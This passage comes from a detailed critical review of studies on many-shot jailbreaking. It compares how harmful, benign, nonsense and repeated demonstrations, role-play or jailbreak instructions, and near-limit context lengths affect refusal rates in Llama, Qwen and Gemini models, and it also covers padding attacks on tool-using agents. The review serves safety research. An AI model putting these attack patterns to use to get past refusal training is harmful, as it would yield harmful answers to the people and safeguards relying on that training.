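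The size of the short demonstrations is also in some doubt. The paper's text and results refer to 2,048 short demonstrations, but its table of dataset statistics lists a set of 1,024 averaging about 123 tokens each, not 64. At that size, 2,048 demonstrations would need about 250,000 tokens, nearly twice the context window, so the table probably describes a different version of the set. If the statistics are right and the labels in the results are wrong, the results in the short column of the table above were measured at different lengths from those shown.

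### Three phases, but not in every model

Kim and colleagues describe three phases as the prompt grows: an early peak at 512 to 1,024 tokens, a decline, and a rebound near the maximum length. They suggest the phases reflect weaknesses in the models' architecture. The next table shows the phases in the medium set, with the role-play instruction that the team used in most of its experiments. The number of demonstrations at the early peak is in brackets.

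| Model | No demonstrations | Early peak | Lowest rate after the peak | Full length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 10.4% | 21.0% (1) | 3.6% | 86.6% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 35.8% | 78.8% (1) | 0.0% | 14.2% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 7.1% | 26.0% (2) | 0.0% | 4.2% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 6.0% | 36.0% (2) | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 2.0% | 10.0% (2) | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 3.1% | 48.7% (2) | 0.0% | 84.8% |

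The rates for all six models peak early and then decline, though the peak for Llama-3.1-8B is five questions out of 50. Only two models have a large rebound. The rate for Qwen2.5-72B at full length equals about two questions, which is lower than its rate with no demonstrations. The position of the peak also depends on the demonstrations. Llama-3.1-8B peaked at 21.6% with 128 demonstrations from the short set, or about 8,000 tokens.

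Llama-3.1-8B and Llama-3.2-3B scored zero at full length in all three density sets. If length alone were enough to defeat refusal training, they should have given at least some harmful answers. Training against this attack may explain the zeros. In *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta reports a mitigation that neutralised longer attacks, even those with 256 demonstrations. Kim and colleagues also tested Llama-3.1-8B before instruction training and found it more vulnerable to the harmful demonstrations. But Llama-3.1-70B, from the same family, still gave harmful answers to more than 80% of the questions at full length.

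The prompt's layout may also help explain the zeros. Kim and colleagues marked the turns of each demonstration with ordinary text labels. In *Mitigating Many-Shot Jailbreaking*, invented markers almost eliminated harmful answers from Llama-3.1-8B on three sets of harmful questions, though most attacks meant to make the model insult the user still worked. The paper suggests that the 8-billion-parameter model may have had trouble parsing unfamiliar markers. If so, the zeros may partly reflect a failure to recognise the demonstrations as a conversation, and a different layout might have produced a curve more like the one from 2024.

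The smallest models may have been unable to use such long prompts. *Bootstrap Your Own Context Length* (2024) reports that Meta's own 1-billion and 3-billion-parameter Llama models failed almost completely at 128,000 tokens on RULER, a test of ordinary long-context ability. Kim and colleagues took the low success rates of Llama-3.2-1B as a sign of strong safety training. But a model that can no longer follow the prompt could also score zero, if the judge doesn't consider its output harmful.

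### Six topics

Anil and colleagues found in 2024 that demonstrations on varied topics worked better than demonstrations on a single unrelated topic. To test this, Kim and colleagues used GPT-4o to sort harmful exchanges into six subjects: adult content, crime, cybersecurity, psychological harm, discrimination and privacy. They filled the context window with demonstrations on one subject at a time and compared the results with the medium set, which mixed subjects. The medium set had no consistent advantage, and Kim and colleagues concluded that topic has limited influence.

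Their figures do show that single-topic prompts can work very well. At full length, all six topics were more effective against Qwen2.5-14B than the mixed set, with success rates from 32.0% to 72.0% compared with 14.2%. But the differences between topics are too large to dismiss. At full length, the rate for Llama-3.1-70B ranged from 42.8% with discrimination to 100% with crime, and the rate for Qwen2.5-7B ranged from 46.0% with psychological harm to 95.6% with cybersecurity.

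The results for Llama-3.2-3B are the clearest evidence that content matters at a fixed length. With 256 demonstrations about privacy (roughly 30,000 tokens), the model gave harmful answers to all 50 questions in all five runs. It gave harmful answers 6.0% of the time with 128 mixed demonstrations and never with 512 short ones, though both sets were about 32,000 tokens long. The paper reports some differences between topics "for certain models at specific context lengths", which understates a gap this large.

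The single-topic demonstrations averaged between 119 and 153 tokens, compared with 248 in the mixed set, so between 804 and 1,022 of them fitted into the window instead of 512. This makes the comparison flawed, because any advantage of a single topic could come partly from the higher number of demonstrations or from their shorter answers.

Kim and colleagues suggest that their result differs from the 2024 one because they took their demonstrations from public datasets, whereas Anil and colleagues generated theirs with models that had not been through refusal training. If an attack works by showing a model harmful patterns that it has not seen before, familiar public examples might be less effective. One weakness in this explanation is that the topic sets also drew on five datasets that contained only questions, which the team answered using an uncensored model. The mixed set came from datasets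 that already had answers, so new material could have helped the single-topic sets in this comparison.

The two experiments also used different test questions. Anil and colleagues kept the test questions in one category and drew the demonstrations from others. Kim and colleagues used the same 50 questions throughout and did not report results by question subject, so each topic set may match some questions and not others. There is a hint of agreement between the studies on discrimination. Demonstrations from that category failed completely against questions about deception in 2024, and discrimination was the least effective topic at full length for Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen2.5-14B and the second least effective for Qwen2.5-7B.

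The formula from Zhang and colleagues subtracts a term for similar demonstrations, which implies that variety should help in a prompt of fixed size. The 2025 results don't show that advantage, but a fair test would need to compare single-topic and mixed sets whose demonstrations have the same size and origin.

### The opening instruction

The early peak depends heavily on the instruction at the start of the prompt. Kim and colleagues compared a neutral instruction that describes a helpful assistant, a role-play instruction that assigns the model a role without restrictions, and an explicit jailbreak that had already circulated publicly. The table shows success rates as the number of demonstrations from the medium set increases.

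| Model and instruction | 0 | 1 | 16 | 64 | 256 | 512 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, neutral | 0.0% | 1.6% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 10.0% | 92.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, role-play | 10.4% | 21.0% | 4.2% | 3.6% | 6.8% | 86.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, explicit jailbreak | 97.2% | 60.4% | 27.6% | 0.0% | 9.2% | 96.8% |
| Llama-3.1-70B, neutral | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 2.0% | 4.0% | 78.0% |
| Llama-3.1-70B, role-play | 3.3% | 44.0% | 0.0% | 0.7% | 4.0% | 88.0% |
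| Llama-3.1-70B, explicit jailbreak | 86.7% | 90.7% | 6.0% | 2.0% | 4.0% | 78.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, neutral | 2.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, role-play | 2.0% | 2.2% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, explicit jailbreak | 27.6% | 91.2% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

(The paper gives two figures for Llama-3.1-70B with the role-play instruction and 512 demonstrations, 88.0% here and 84.8% in the density test.)

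With the neutral instruction, the success rate had no early peak and stayed near zero until the last one or two doublings of length. The role-play instruction and the first demonstrations seem to have reinforced each other. On Llama-3.1-70B, one demonstration raised the success rate from 3.3% to 44.0% after the role-play instruction but had no effect after the neutral one.

The fall that followed is harder to explain. The explicit jailbreak worked on Qwen2.5-7B 97.2% of the time with no demonstrations and never with 64. The demonstrations all showed an assistant answering harmful requests, so in-context learning should have kept the rate high. Kim and colleagues link the decline to earlier findings that models perform worse in longer contexts and use material in the middle of them poorly.

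Signal dilution could explain the fall if length weakens the influence of the jailbreak instruction as well as the refusal signal. The instruction was always at the beginning, so each added demonstration moved it further from the final question and made it a smaller share of the prompt. Alternatively, dozens of harmful exchanges may have made the prompt's harmful purpose easier for the model to detect. Moving the instruction to the end would help distinguish these explanations, because distance could no longer weaken it, but the researchers did not vary its position.

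They chose the role-play instruction for their later experiments because it showed all three phases most clearly. An early peak in those experiments is therefore a joint effect of the instruction and the text that follows it, so we can't tell from these results what the same text would do after an ordinary instruction.

The rebound doesn't have this problem. At full length, Qwen2.5-7B's success rate was between 86.6% and 96.8% across the three instructions, and Qwen2.5-14B's was between 14.2% and 23.6%. This result and the density test are the best support in the harmful-demonstration data for an effect of length. In the two models with a large rebound, the last doubling of length made more difference than changing the instruction or changing the number of demonstrations sixteenfold.

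### The jump at the context limit

The demonstrations in the medium set total 128,272 tokens, about 98% of the 131,072-token context window. The next shorter prompt had half as many, and the researchers tested nothing in between. The success rate of Llama-3.1-70B could have risen gradually from 64,000 tokens or jumped in the last few thousand. Only a gradual rise would suggest that context length in general weakens refusal.

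General ability also falls in this range. *RULER* (Hsieh, Sun and colleagues, 2024) tests models on 13 artificial tasks, such as finding numbers hidden in a long text, tracing chains of variables and picking out the most frequent words. Its scores for the Llama models and Gemini 1.5 Pro, and those for the Qwen models in the *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025), can be compared with the attack success rates that Kim and colleagues measured with the medium set. Kim and colleagues included Google's Gemini as an extra test because its safety filter can be switched off.

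| Model | RULER score, 64K to 128K tokens | Attack success, 64K to 128K tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 82.3 to 55.1 | 6.8% to 86.6% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 88.4 to 66.6 | 4.0% to 84.8% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 86.7 to 78.1 | 0.0% to 14.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 84.7 to 77.0 | 0.0% to 0.0% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 93.0 to 88.4 | 0.0% to 4.2% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 95.9 to 94.4 | 20.6% to 31.1% |

The two models that lost more than 20 points on RULER are the two with a large rebound. This correlation covers only six models, but it suggests that the rebound is part of a wider breakdown rather than a specific failure of refusal. Llama-3.2-3B is an exception, since it had no rebound even though *Bootstrap Your Own Context Length* found that it had almost no ability left at this length. A breakdown may lead one model to comply and another to produce nothing useful.

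A breakdown could look like a successful attack if the model copies text from its prompt. When Hsieh and colleagues gave Yi-34B a word-counting task at 128,000 tokens, more than 80% of its output was copied from an example at the start of the prompt. It did not do this with short prompts, and this copying was less common in some other models. If a model copied from a prompt full of harmful answers, the judge might count the output as harmful even if it was unrelated to the question. Kim and colleagues report success rates at full length but not how many of the answers were relevant.

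Length can reduce a model's ability well before the context limit, even when the added text has no content. *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval* (2025) reports that inserting only whitespace lowered Llama-3-8B's accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, by 11 to 21 points from 63.2%. So length could plausibly affect behaviour too. But at 16,000 to 64,000 tokens, attacks with the medium set and a neutral instruction almost never succeeded, except for a 10% success rate against Qwen2.5-7B at 64,000 tokens. If length weakened refusals in that range, it did not weaken them enough to produce many harmful answers.

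Gemini's results suggest that nearness to the context limit may matter more than the number of tokens. Gemini's window holds 1 million tokens, so a prompt of 128,000 fills only about an eighth of it. The success rate peaked at 46.4% with four demonstrations and was 31.1% at 128,000 tokens. It rose about ten points in the last doubling, but with 50 questions that is hard to distinguish from noise. Gemini also differs from the other models in many ways besides its window, so this is weak evidence.

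For the Qwen models, the way the software handled positions may also have contributed. According to the *Qwen2.5-1M Technical Report* (2025), the developers trained Qwen2.5-72B on sequences of at most 32,000 tokens, and its use at 128,000 depends on methods that stretch its position coding. The *Qwen2.5 Technical Report* (2024) gives Qwen2.5-7B a RULER score of 55.1 at 128,000 tokens with two such methods and 31.4 without them. Kim and colleagues mention only one of the two, YaRN, and describe it as stretching an original length of 131,072 tokens by a factor of 4, although stretching the 32,000-token training length by that factor would have been enough. This may be a misprint, but if it isn't, the Qwen models may have been running with an unsuitable setting.

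Hsieh and colleagues report that Meta trained Llama-3.1-70B on contexts of 128,000 tokens, so poor extrapolation beyond the training length can't explain the model's rebound. Its RULER score still fell by 22 points, so training a model at a given length doesn't guarantee that it works well at that length.

A better test would include a version of Qwen2.5-7B with a context window of 1 million tokens, which Kim and colleagues left out. It scores 84.4 on RULER at 128,000 tokens, compared with 55.1 for the ordinary version. If the same prompts produced a high success rate in both versions, the number of tokens would be the more likely cause. If the rate stayed low in the version with the larger window, the rebound would probably come from running a model near the limit of what it can process.

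## May 2025: benign, repeated and meaningless text in place of harmful demonstrations

Kim and colleagues also replaced the harmful demonstrations with other text of about the same total length, and some replacements worked at least as well. At about 128,000 tokens, Llama-3.1-70B gave harmful answers to 84.8% of the questions after harmful demonstrations, 95.3% after dummy Latin and 14.7% after essays. So an attack can succeed without harmful demonstrations, but the number of tokens doesn't determine whether it will.

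### The seven replacements

The table compares each replacement with the main set of 512 varied harmful demonstrations, which has 128,272 tokens.

| Replacement | Tokens | What stays the same | What changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benign demonstrations | 126,677 | Number, average size and layout of demonstrations | The requests are harmless |
| Half harmful, half benign | 127,863 | Number, average size and layout | Half of the requests are harmless |
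| Dummy Latin demonstrations | 126,813 | Number, average size and layout | The text has no meaning, and the answers repeat sentences |
| Essays | 126,267 | Total length | No dialogue and no harmful requests |
| Dummy Latin prose | 127,719 | Total length | No dialogue and no meaning |
| One harmful demonstration, repeated | Not reported | Number, layout and harmful content | No variety |
| One benign demonstration, repeated | Not reported | Number and layout | No variety and no harmful requests |

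The benign demonstrations came from OpenOrca, a public dataset of questions and answers for training models to follow instructions. The essays were 116 pieces by the programmer and investor Paul Graham, and the dummy Latin was lorem ipsum, the placeholder text designers use.

The paper says each dataset fills about 128,000 tokens, but its table of statistics leaves out the two repeated sets. The benign questions it lists for them are short. One asks what type of legal system Italy has, and another is a line of algebra. The answers would have to average more than 200 tokens for 512 copies to reach 128,000 tokens. If the answers were shorter than that, the prompts with repeated demonstrations were shorter than the others.

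The replacement text was harmless in most cases, but every prompt still began with the role-play instruction, which tells the model to drop its restrictions, and ended with a real harmful question. Kim and colleagues argue that their results show the limits of filters that look for harmful input. That may be true of a filter that checks only the demonstrations, but one that checks the whole prompt could still detect the instruction and the question.

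The next table gives the success rates for Llama-3.1-70B, the model that the replacements affected most. Lengths for the sets made of demonstrations assume about 250 tokens per demonstration, so 32 demonstrations count as 8,000 tokens.

| Approximate tokens | Harmful | Mixed | Benign | Dummy demonstrations | Essays | Dummy prose | Repeated harmful | Repeated benign |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
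| 2,000 | 4.0% | 29.0% | 89.5% | 60.5% | 20.7% | 47.3% | 18.8% | 52.0% |
| 4,000 | 0.0% | 7.0% | 57.0% | 57.5% | 86.0% | 48.0% | 21.6% | 53.6% |
| 8,000 | 2.0% | 2.0% | 44.5% | 47.0% | 91.3% | 56.0% | 21.2% | 68.4% |
| 16,000 | 1.3% | 2.0% | 33.0% | 14.0% | 78.7% | 45.3% | 19.6% | 48.8% |
| 32,000 | 4.2% | 2.0% | 1.0% | 0.0% | 46.7% | 28.0% | 4.8% | 32.4% |
| 64,000 | 4.0% | 2.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 17.3% | 29.3% | 0.8% | 21.2% |
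| 128,000 | 84.8% | 67.7% | 33.1% | 76.0% | 14.7% | 95.3% | 79.1% | 84.5% |

### Benign and mixed demonstrations

Kim and colleagues concluded that benign demonstrations work about as well as harmful ones or better, and that in the Llama models they work better at every context length. Their appendix tables support the claim about Llama models only for Llama-3.1-8B, where benign demonstrations matched or beat harmful ones throughout, although neither set exceeded 22%. In Llama-3.1-70B, benign demonstrations did much better up to 16,000 tokens and much worse at 128,000. In Llama-3.2-3B, harmful ones did better with one, two or 64 demonstrations.

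The researchers infer that models given many-shot prompts develop a general tendency to respond to whatever the user asks, rather than learning a specifically harmful pattern. This is still in-context learning, because the model would be learning from the examples to always answer. But it can't be the whole explanation, because harmful demonstrations also show an assistant that always answers, even when the request is harmful, so they should work at least as well as benign ones. On Llama-3.1-70B at 2,000 tokens, harmful demonstrations succeeded 4.0% of the time, compared with 89.5% for benign ones. Harmful demonstrations may also have made the prompt easier to recognise as an attack.

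When the number of tokens stays the same and the harmful fraction falls from 1 to ½ (the mixed set) to 0, the success rate for Llama-3.1-70B at full length falls from 84.8% to 67.7% to 33.1%. In-context learning predicts a decline of this kind. But for Qwen2.5-7B the rates are 86.6%, 50.0% and 70.8%, so the mixed set had a lower success rate than either pure set.

The other comparison keeps the number of harmful demonstrations at about 256 and adds 256 benign ones, which doubles the length. The success rate rose from 4.0% to 67.7% on Llama-3.1-70B and from 6.8% to 50.0% on Qwen2.5-7B. Benign demonstrations should provide little evidence that the assistant answers harmful requests, so an effect of length explains the rise more easily than in-context learning does. But this evidence depends entirely on the jump near the context limit, where both models also lose much of their general ability.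 At shorter lengths, doubling the length with benign demonstrations did not have the same effect. On Llama-3.1-70B, the success rate was 4.2% with 128 harmful demonstrations alone and 2.0% with about 128 of each kind.

All the benign demonstrations came from one dataset, so some of these results may depend on its style or subjects. Dai and Patel later used three sources of benign demonstrations, including length-controlled, harmless rewrites of harmful requests, and got consistent results across all three.

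### Essays and dummy Latin

The essays remove the dialogue, so the model sees no examples of an assistant answering. Kim and colleagues found that attacks using essays succeeded most often at roughly 4,000 to 16,000 tokens, compared with 512 to 1,024 for demonstrations. They interpret the later peak as an extreme case of low density, since the essays contain almost no exchanges. They conclude that the model's vulnerability comes from context length rather than harmful content.

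The first part of the essay results fits that conclusion well. The success rate on Llama-3.1-70B rose from 2.7% at 512 tokens to 91.3% at about 8,000. The essays contained nothing for the model to imitate, so this increase is some of the study's best evidence that added text can weaken refusals. Llama-3.1-8B, which almost never answered after harmful demonstrations, reached 44.0% at the same length.

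But both rates then fell, to 14.7% and zero at 128,000 tokens, which should not happen if longer text weakens refusals. Greater length might also have weakened the effect of the role-play instruction, and an experiment with essays and the neutral instruction could test that. But a weaker effect would not explain why 8,000 tokens of harmful demonstrations succeeded only 2.0% of the time, because the instruction was the same and just as far from the question.

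The dummy Latin also removes meaning. In one version, Kim and colleagues arranged it as questions and answers, with one sentence as each question and repeated sentences as the answer. In the other, they joined paragraphs of it into continuous prose. They suggest that an attack's success might be "completely independent" of the text's meaning.

At full length, the prose had a higher success rate than the question-and-answer version in all six models, although the difference was under 10 points in four of them. On Llama-3.1-70B the rates were 95.3% and 76.0%. This is evidence against the idea that the question-and-answer layout suggests compliance, though an imperfect test of it, because the dummy answers were also more repetitive than the prose. The 95.3% result is also hard to explain by in-context learning, since the prose contained no dialogue or compliant behaviour.

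The judge only classified replies as accepting or rejecting the question. If the model replied to a harmful question with more Latin, the judge might have counted the reply as harmful, so a high success rate after dummy text could include meaningless replies.

Kim and colleagues also report that larger models were more vulnerable to dummy text, and connect this to a trade-off between capability and safety. The Llama results fit this, since 70B was much more vulnerable than 8B and 3B at full length, but the Qwen results don't. With dummy demonstrations, the highest rate at any length for Qwen2.5 was 22.8% for the 7B model, 78.8% for 14B and 19.0% for 72B.

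### One demonstration repeated

Repeating one demonstration keeps the dialogue but removes the variety. Kim and colleagues concluded that repeating one demonstration was consistently more successful than using varied harmful ones in the Llama models. This holds for most prompts of medium length. With 32 demonstrations, Llama-3.1-8B gave harmful answers 32.8% of the time after a repeated harmful demonstration, 35.6% of the time after a repeated benign one, and never after the varied harmful set.

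The repeated harmful set did not outperform the varied one on the shortest prompts. With one demonstration, Llama-3.2-3B's success rate was 14.0% in the varied harmful set and 0.8% in the repeated harmful set. Nothing had been repeated yet, so the difference must come from the choice of demonstration. At full length on Llama-3.1-70B, the success rates of the two repeated sets (79.1% and 84.5%) were no higher than that of the varied harmful set.

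The result for Llama-3.1-8B contradicts the simplest in-context learning explanation, which predicts that copies of one harmful demonstration are less effective than varied ones. It also contradicts signal dilution, which predicts no difference. Meta's training against many-shot attacks could be responsible. If Meta trained the model to refuse after long series of varied harmful exchanges, a series of identical ones might not have triggered a refusal.

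Repetition had the opposite effect on Qwen2.5-7B at full length, lowering the success rate from 86.6% with varied harmful demonstrations to 4.4% with a single one repeated. With benign demonstrations, the rate fell from 70.8% to 8.4%. Less evidence of harmful compliance could explain only the drop with harmful demonstrations, so variety seems to matter in this model for some other reason.

### Eight texts at full length

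The next table gives the success rates for all six models at about 128,000 tokens.

| Text before the question | Llama-3.1-70B | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-14B | Qwen2.5-72B | Llama-3.2-3B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Varied harmful | 84.8% | 86.6% | 14.2% | 4.2% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Half harmful, half benign | 67.7% | 50.0% | 1.2% | 13.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Varied benign | 33.1% | 70.8% | 3.6% | 3.4% | 2.4% | 2.0% |
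| Dummy demonstrations | 76.0% | 10.0% | 12.4% | 3.0% | 4.8% | 4.0% |
| Essays | 14.7% | 67.6% | 16.4% | 8.7% | 9.2% | 0.0% |
| Dummy prose | 95.3% | 18.4% | 26.8% | 7.3% | 7.2% | 5.2% |
| Repeated harmful | 79.1% | 4.4% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 2.8% | 0.4% |
| Repeated benign | 84.5% | 8.4% | 0.0% | 1.0% | 4.8% | 0.8% |

Length alone did not determine success, since the rates for Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen2.5-7B each span about 80 points down their columns. Harmful demonstrations were not necessary for high rates either, because dummy prose was more successful than varied harmful demonstrations in five of the six models, all except Qwen2.5-7B.

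The two models with high rates were vulnerable to different texts. Llama-3.1-70B gave harmful answers most of the time after every text except benign demonstrations and essays. Qwen2.5-7B gave them at least half the time after the four varied, meaningful texts, and less than a fifth of the time after repeated or meaningless ones. No single ranking of the texts by how well they work fits both models.

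In the other four models, a full context window did little to help the attack. Qwen2.5-14B gave harmful answers to about 35% of the questions with the role-play instruction and no added text. At full length, all eight texts lowered that rate, two of them to zero. Llama-3.1-8B never exceeded 5.2% at full length, but it was much more vulnerable to shorter prompts of harmless text, with peaks of 40.0% for dummy demonstrations and 41.6% for dummy prose.

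These results also show that, at least in these two models, the jump near the context limit depends on what fills the window, not only on how full it is. With harmful demonstrations, the attack success rates for Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen2.5-7B rose by about 80 points between 64,000 and 128,000 tokens. With essays, the rate for Llama-3.1-70B fell from 17.3% to 14.7%. In Qwen2.5-7B, none of the four repeated or meaningless texts raised the rate by more than five points.

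The texts differ slightly in length, and the essays are the shortest in the table, with about 2,000 fewer tokens than the varied harmful set. Their length doesn't explain their low success rate on Llama-3.1-70B, because Kim and colleagues' set of demonstrations about crime was 351 tokens shorter than the essays, and the model answered every question after it.

### How much of this could be noise

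If *p* is the success rate, its standard error from the choice of the 50 test questions is

SE = √(*p*(1 − *p*) / 50)

This gives about 7 percentage points when *p* is 0.5 and about 4 when it is 0.1. For two conditions with success rates near 50% and independent errors, the standard error of the difference is about 10 points. The true figure may be smaller, because every condition used the same questions and a hard question was probably hard in all of them. The paper doesn't report results for individual questions, so readers can't calculate the true figure.

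The largest differences are well outside this range. The 52-point gap between harmful and benign demonstrations on Llama-3.1-70B is about six standard errors, and the gap between dummy prose and essays is larger still. The 17-point gap between the harmful and mixed sets is only about two standard errors, as is the 21-point gap between the benign and mixed sets on Qwen2.5-7B. The tables allow dozens of comparisons, so some differences of that size should appear by chance. Most differences among the four more resistant models are too small to interpret. Even a score of zero out of 50 is compatible with a true rate of up to about 6%.

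The paper's standard deviations leave out any error from the choice of questions, and they can also be misleadingly small. Qwen2.5-7B's success rate with mixed demonstrations was 8.0% with 32 demonstrations, 45.6% with 64 and 0.0% with 128, yet the reported deviation for the 45.6% figure is only 0.9 points. An effect of length is unlikely to appear at 16,000 tokens and vanish at 32,000. A few particular demonstrations, present in all five runs, could more easily have caused the spike.

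The repeated sets have much larger deviations, up to 31 points, even though shuffling identical copies changes nothing and the models always chose the most likely token. The paper lists five harmful and five benign questions for these sets, so each run probably used a different demonstration. If so, the deviations show how much the choice of demonstration matters.

On Llama-3.1-70B at full length, the repeated harmful set had a mean success rate of 79.1%, with a standard deviation of 25.9 points. Four demonstrations with success rates of about 90% and one of about 30% would produce roughly those figures. The standard error of a mean over five demonstrations would be about 12 points, so the mean can't be distinguished from the repeated benign set's 84.5%.

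### The effect of a single benign demonstration

Some of the largest effects appeared in very short prompts. With the role-play instruction and no demonstrations, Llama-3.1-70B gave harmful answers to 3.0% of the questions. Adding one benign demonstration of about 250 tokens raised the rate to 83.0%, while adding one harmful demonstration instead raised it to about 45%.

The result does not depend on one unusual demonstration. The repeated benign set also starts with a single benign demonstration, and its result at that step appears to average over five different ones. The mean success rate was 66.0%, with a deviation of 8.7 points. The effect was much smaller in other models. In the main benign set, one demonstration raised the rate from 35.2% to 53.6% on Qwen2.5-14B and from 2.0% to 14.0% on Llama-3.1-8B, but had no clear effect on Qwen2.5-7B.

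Signal dilution can't easily explain such a large change from so little text. Suppose the instruction and question take up about 350 tokens, and one demonstration brings the total to 600. In the earlier toy model of attention, with the same invented values, the refusal signal's share would fall only from 0.77 to 0.65. At 32,000 tokens it would fall to about 0.03, yet the success rate after benign demonstrations of that length was 1.0%.

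The dummy demonstrations control for length. One dummy demonstration has about as many tokens as one benign demonstration and the same layout, but it raised the rate on Llama-3.1-70B only from 2.5% to 4.5%. The difference of nearly 80 points between the two must therefore come from the benign demonstration's content.

The results also don't fit the simple Bayesian account, in which each demonstration contributes the same evidence and so multiplies the odds of complying by the same amount. The first benign demonstration raised the compliance rate from 3.0% to 83.0%, which multiplies the odds by about 158. The second raised it to 89.5%, which multiplies them by only about 1.7. The change looks more like a switch between two ways of reading the prompt. For example, an ordinary, helpful exchange after the role-play instruction might suggest that the assistant has already accepted the role. Kim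 and colleagues did not test this.

They also did not test benign demonstrations with the neutral instruction. One harmful demonstration had no effect on this model with that instruction, so a benign one might have had no effect either. The result therefore doesn't imply that one harmless exchange weakens refusals in ordinary use.

### Gemini 1.5 Pro

Kim and colleagues tested four of the texts on Gemini 1.5 Pro. At full length, repeated demonstrations almost never worked on Gemini, though they worked about as well as varied harmful ones on Llama-3.1-70B. Kim and colleagues nevertheless say the results confirm similar patterns across different models.

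| Demonstrations | Varied harmful | Repeated harmful | Repeated benign |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 13.9% | 13.9% | 13.1% |
| 2 | 32.1% | 14.0% | 28.5% |
| 4 | 46.4% | 10.2% | 26.0% |
| 32 | 31.6% | 4.4% | 9.3% |
| 128 | 31.8% | 2.8% | 9.3% |
| 512 | 31.1% | 0.8% | 3.0% |

Repeating the same demonstration hundreds of times, whether harmful or benign, lowered the success rate below its starting point, while varied harmful demonstrations kept it at about 31%. The gap of about 30 points at 512 demonstrations is more than four standard errors, so it is unlikely to be noise.

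In-context learning explains this better than signal dilution does. The three prompts were probably about equally long, but only the one with varied examples of harmful compliance kept the rate above its starting point. The team did not test varied benign demonstrations on Gemini, so it is unclear whether the variety or the harmful content was responsible.

The essays partly answer the question, since they are varied but harmless. Their success rate rose to 48.8% and then fell to 0.6%, which suggests that variety alone was not enough to keep it high. But the table lists the essay results by number of demonstrations, which essays don't have. If the lengths doubled from 512 to 131,072 tokens, there would be nine of them, the same as the number of essay results. If the results correspond to those lengths, the 0.6% is the result at full length.

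Gemini had no jump like the one repeated demonstrations produced in Llama-3.1-70B, possibly because none of these prompts came near Gemini's context limit.

### Llama-3.1-8B before and after instruction training

On the base version of Llama-3.1-8B, before instruction training, harmful demonstrations worked better than benign ones, as expected from in-context learning. After instruction training, benign demonstrations worked better, as the model had become more resistant to harmful ones and more vulnerable to benign ones. The paper shows the base model's results only in a graph, without exact numbers, so the size of the reversal is hard to judge.

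The researchers describe the base model as having a "robust defense" against benign demonstrations, which is an odd phrase for a model that had no refusal training. The judge may not have counted the model's answers as harmful because they were vague or unrelated to the harmful questions.

Meta's training against many-shot attacks could explain the reversal, since it would probably have lowered the success rate more for harmful demonstrations than for other text. This would fit the trained model's results. Its success rate never exceeded 10.0% with the main harmful set but reached 40.0% or more with essays and both kinds of dummy Latin.

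If this explanation is right, the poor performance of harmful demonstrations is also weak evidence of how language models in general respond to them. Comparing the model with a version that had ordinary refusal training but no examples of many-shot attacks would show how much of the reversal came from training on those examples.

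## Late 2025: long padding with no demonstrations

Padding is text that researchers add to a prompt only to make it longer. It doesn't show an assistant answering harmful questions, so the model has no examples of compliance to imitate, which makes padding the cleanest test of length. If signal dilution is the cause, refusals should fall in every model as the padding grows, but if in-context learning is the cause, they should change little. The May 2025 experiments used essays and dummy Latin as padding, but their prompts also included instructions to drop restrictions, so length was not the only possible reason for the model to comply.

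In December 2025, researchers reported padding experiments on agents, which are models that carry out tasks by calling software tools. Refusals of harmful tasks rose with padding in one model, fell in another and changed little in two more.

### The agent experiments

The tasks came from *AgentHarm* (2024), a benchmark of harmful tasks that usually take several tool calls, with harmless tasks for comparison. The tools are simulated, so the agents could not do real damage. The team used the easiest version of the tasks, which includes detailed instructions and hints, so that failures would reflect the padding rather than poor planning. AgentHarm's default instruction only describes a helpful agent that calls the tools it needs. If the team kept that instruction, the padding was acting on the agents' ordinary tendency to refuse.

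The four models were OpenAI's GPT-4.1-nano and GPT-5, xAI's Grok 4 Fast, and DeepSeek-V3.1. Padding ran up to 200,000 tokens, except with GPT-5, which could not handle that much, so the team stopped at 150,000. They placed the padding either before or after the task and used four kinds:

| Padding | Source | What it adds besides length |
|---|---|---|
| Random tokens | A tokenizer's vocabulary | Text unlike anything a user would write |
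| Unrelated text | Fiction in five genres | Coherent prose |
| Related text | Wikipedia articles and textbooks | The general subject of the harmful task |
| Other tasks | Harmless and harmful task descriptions | Competing requests, with an instruction to ignore them |

Only the first two are close to pure filler. The researchers expected that related text might increase refusals in categories such as fraud, because it draws attention to the sensitive subject. The other tasks include harmful requests without answers, which could have the same effect.

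The team scored each run with a rubric that gave credit for each completed part of the task, and used a judge model to decide whether the agent had refused. Under AgentHarm's rules, a reply counts as a refusal if it only declines on ethical, legal or moral grounds, or if it is very short and clearly declines. A reply that cites missing information or a technical fault does not count. GPT-5 often declined by offering a harmless alternative, which the usual judge missed, so the team used a stronger judge with stricter instructions for that model. Its refusal rate is therefore not strictly comparable with the others, but its trend is still informative.

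### Refusals moved in opposite directions

GPT-4.1-nano refused about 5% of harmful tasks without padding and about 40% with 200,000 tokens of it. Grok 4 Fast refused about 80% without padding and fewer with it, but the paper is inconsistent about the size of the drop. The abstract gives a final rate of about 10%, while the main text reports that the rate halved, which would leave it near 40%.

GPT-5 kept a high refusal rate throughout. DeepSeek-V3.1 refused 10% to 20% of tasks in most categories of harm, whatever the length, and never refused tasks about disinformation or copyright. GPT-4.1-nano's refusals of tasks involving financial fraud and illegal activities jumped at around 50,000 tokens, before its refusals in other categories rose.

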